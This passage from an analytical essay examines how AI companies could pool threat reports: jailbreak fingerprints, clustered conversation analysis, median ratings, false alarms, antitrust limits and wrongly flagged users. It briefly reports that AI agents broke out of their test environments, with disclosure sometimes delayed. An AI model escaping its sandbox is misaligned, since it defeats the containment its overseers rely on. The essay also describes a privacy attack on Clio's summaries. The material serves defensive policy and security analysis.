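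The 92% depends on the test's equal mix of attacks and harmless pairs. From the published figures, about 8% of the unrelated pairs must also have matched. If that rate held in a log of 100,000 unrelated prompts, a single warning would produce about 8,000 false matches. A service could reduce that number by using a stricter cut-off or looking only at the closest matches. It should still read its own matching prompts before acting against anyone, because the fingerprint doesn't show whether the original prompt was malicious.

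The formal privacy guarantee is also weak. Gill and colleagues set the privacy parameter at 2 for each bit, so changing one bit changes the probability of any fingerprint by a factor of at most *e*², or about 7.4. These factors multiply, and unrelated prompts may differ in hundreds of bits, so by the usual definition a whole prompt has almost no guaranteed privacy. Its protection depends mainly on the information lost in the first three steps.

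Gill and colleagues designed the method for services within one organisation and tested it on artificial variants of attacks. Competing companies would at least have to agree on an embedding model, because fingerprints from different models aren't comparable.

### Forty conversations at each of six companies

BinaryShield is useful only after a service has recognised an attack. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for patterns nobody has specified in advance. Anthropic uses it on conversations with its model, Claude. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries with k-means, and a language model writes a title and description for each group. Another check removes any description that still contains private information.

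In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. Such patterns may not be visible in any single conversation.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes make the published summaries reveal private information from someone else's conversation. In August 2026, Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, reported that outside testers could not reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test didn't cover this type of attacker.

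As a further safeguard, Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. Annamalai and colleagues give fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Suppose six companies each run a similar system with a minimum of 50 conversations, and each has 40 conversations from the same harmful campaign. Every company drops its group, so none reports the campaign, although together they hold 240 conversations. As in two-level clustering, the coordinator can't recover what the sites leave out.

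The companies could lower the limit. If 50 related conversations are spread over six companies, at least one company has nine or more, because six times eight is 48. A limit of nine would ensure that at least one company keeps the group. But it would allow descriptions of groups of only nine conversations, which gives users less privacy.

Alternatively, the companies could agree on a list of categories and add up their counts with a system like Prio, which reveals only the total. They would then see the total of 240 without any company revealing its own 40. A range check could cap each count at 49, since a company with more can report the group on its own. If the other five report zero, one lying company could then raise the total to at most 49, just below the limit, but two lying companies could exceed it together. Any five companies could also work out the sixth's count by pooling their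 numbers and subtracting them from the total.

Adding up counts works only for patterns the companies can already name. For a new pattern, one company would have to recognise at least one of its 40 conversations as suspicious and send a fingerprint so the others could search their own logs for matches. These remedies are inferences from the methods and do not describe an existing exchange.

### What a median of six can do

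Taking a median of reports requires a common scale. In November 2026, the Forum published a draft scale for jailbreaks, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Tom's Hardware) compares to the standard ratings for software flaws. The draft has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Two measure how much ability an attacker gains and how widely the jailbreak applies, and two measure how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

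The article doesn't mention any plan to pool ratings, but suppose six companies rate the same jailbreak. Four honest companies rate the ability gained as 1, 1, 2 and 2, and two corrupted ones rate it 3 to make a competitor's model look worse. The median is 2. If the corrupted companies instead rate it 0 to protect their own models, the median is 1. Both medians are within the range of the honest ratings.

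A median of ratings from six companies can tolerate at most two corrupted ones, because three would be half. If only four companies send a rating, it can tolerate only one. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues from the first section shows that no rule that allows for two corrupted contributors out of six can guarantee a squared error smaller than the spread of the honest reports. If one of the six is corrupted and the rule allows for one, the bound is a quarter of that spread.

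A median works less well for the other information the companies share, because six companies can't all observe the same attack the way they can all test the same jailbreak.

### A true warning that looks like an outlier

If one company discovers a new kind of attack and the other five have seen nothing, a coordinator who follows the majority will conclude that there is no attack. But the lone report may be the most valuable one in the exchange. As with the ozone hole, the coordinator should label and check it instead of discarding it.

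Suppose an attack is real and each of the six companies has a 30% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one company notices is 88%, but the chance that at least three do is only 26%. If the exchange accepted only warnings confirmed by three companies, so that two corrupted ones couldn't invent a threat, it would reject about 71% of the real attacks that somebody had noticed. The rule would work well against false alarms, because if each company had a 2% chance of raising the same false alarm independently, three or more would do so only about once in 6,500 cases.

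Developers could search their own logs after a single report, but wait for their own evidence, or for confirmation from several independent sources, before blocking an account or changing a safeguard. Searching because of a false report wastes some time, but blocking someone because of one does more harm.

How well members can check a warning depends on its category. A jailbreak report can include the prompt, so the recipient can test it on its own model. If the prompt fails there, the report may still be true, because the models differ. Companies without access to a model may find it harder to check a claim that it has a dangerous capability. A recipient can search its own logs for a reported attacker, but finding nothing may only mean that the attacker hasn't used its service.

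The exchange could also give more weight to companies whose earlier warnings proved correct, but each of the six may send too few warnings to judge its accuracy reliably.

### False alarms, missing reports and copies

A false alarm may be a mistake or a deliberate attempt to harm a competitor. As with false gradients, the coordinator can limit the damage without knowing which it is, but must find out before deciding what to do next. An honest company needs a way to correct a mistake without losing its reputation, or it may stop sending uncertain warnings. The exchange could attach each correction to the original report and send the correction to everyone who received that report.

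Withheld reports are harder to notice because a company that sends nothing may have searched and found nothing, may not have searched, or may have chosen not to share what it found. Members could respond to each warning by stating either that they searched and found nothing or that they did not search, though a dishonest company could still lie.

AI companies have been slow to reveal incidents before. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, AI agents broke out of their test environments in a series of cases that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. No aggregation rule can recover a report that nobody sends, so outside evidence is useful. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue for an international monitoring body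 that doesn't depend on AI developers. It would use public evidence, such as conversations that users post online, although Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that much of the most informative data is proprietary.

Copied reports make a threat seem more likely than it is. Suppose one threat in a hundred is real, and a company's independent warning is ten times as likely when the threat is real as when it isn't. One warning raises the probability from 1% to about 9%. Two independent warnings raise it to 50%, and three to 91%. But if the second and third companies only repeat the first, the probability stays at about 9%.

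Even when every company is honest, one warning can be mistaken for several independent ones. One company may pass on a warning, a second may add it to an internal list, and a third may then report that two companies have confirmed it. To prevent this, each company should state in its report where the evidence came from and whether it observed the event itself. Companies that find matches in their own logs add new evidence, but they can still all make the same mistake if, for example, they use the same detector or the same public list of suspicious addresses.

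### What cybersecurity exchanges add

Security companies have exchanged threat data for much longer. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement on the practice from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. The statement covers technical information such as signs of an attack, threat signatures and defensive measures, but not information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

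A jailbreak or a malicious address fits this model well. A report on a new capability fits less well because it may reveal what a company will release and when. According to Mondaq's analysis, the statement may not settle questions about coordination on capabilities, release timing or the pace of development. Distillation reports that identify customers are also difficult, though this is an inference from the statement's scope.

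The 2014 safeguards cover what companies may share but don't address whether it is true. Gold Eagle, a newer US government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover, is a better comparison for accuracy. It validates reports and removes duplicates before passing them on, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. However, a software flaw is easier to validate than a claim about an attacker because others can often reproduce the flaw.

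### The case for wider sharing

More contributors would make confirmation easier. With twelve companies instead of six, each with a 30% chance of noticing an attack, the probability that at least three notice it rises from 26% to 75%. This assumes that the new members notice attacks independently and as often as the old ones, which may not be true of smaller companies.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields ranked possible improvements to AI security. They placed better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the study's researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a dedicated centre to bring together information on AI threats.

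The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an official sharing centre, but public reports up to mid-November 2026 describe no such centre in operation and no new Forum members. CNA reports that on 12 November a presidential task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report incidents and share cybersecurity information. Several other groups formed or announced plans during the year:

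- The Open Secure AI Alliance, launched in July, develops and shares tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) counts more than 100 members, including Microsoft, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The Linux Foundation vets applicants and has hundreds waiting.
- Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes its model as FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.
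- Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed a declaration in November that commits them to giving early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.
- Singapore's prime minister proposed a pilot scheme in October for countries to share AI incidents and near misses, as The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports.

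The groups' memberships overlap, so the same warning could reach a company by several routes and appear to come from several sources.

### Liability, competition and wrongly flagged users

Companies may withhold a warning that could expose them to lawsuits or penalties. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing should not automatically trigger a duty to report an incident to the authorities, because members would then share less. But such protection could also let a company tell its competitors about a serious incident without telling the public. Legal protection for sharing cyber threat data in the US depends partly on a 2015 law that, as of mid-November 2026, was due to expire in December.

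Another objection is that cooperation could strengthen the largest companies. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited antitrust exemption. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, it would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Gold reported an effort to attach an exemption to military legislation (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026), but Kitson thought progress was unlikely before the end of the year (*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

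Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers can coordinate on safety measures. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that it would favour the industry's biggest firms. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, argued that existing law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety.

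Keeping a threat-sharing group small makes its members easier to trust and its secrets easier to keep, but developers outside the group don't get the warnings.

Sharing threat reports could also harm users who did nothing wrong. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for misuse and is right about 99% of them. The other 100 belong to innocent people, such as security researchers who test models for weaknesses. If only that company blocks these users, they lose access to one service. If it shares their details and five other companies block them without checking, they lose access to six, and each block may look like confirmation of the others.

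The Forum hasn't said publicly whether members share details of individual accounts, and its public documents on the exchange describe no notice or appeal for people a member wrongly reports. Restricting recipients to using reports for security purposes doesn't protect these people, because blocking a suspected attacker is one of those purposes. They would be better protected if each company had to find evidence in its own logs before acting.
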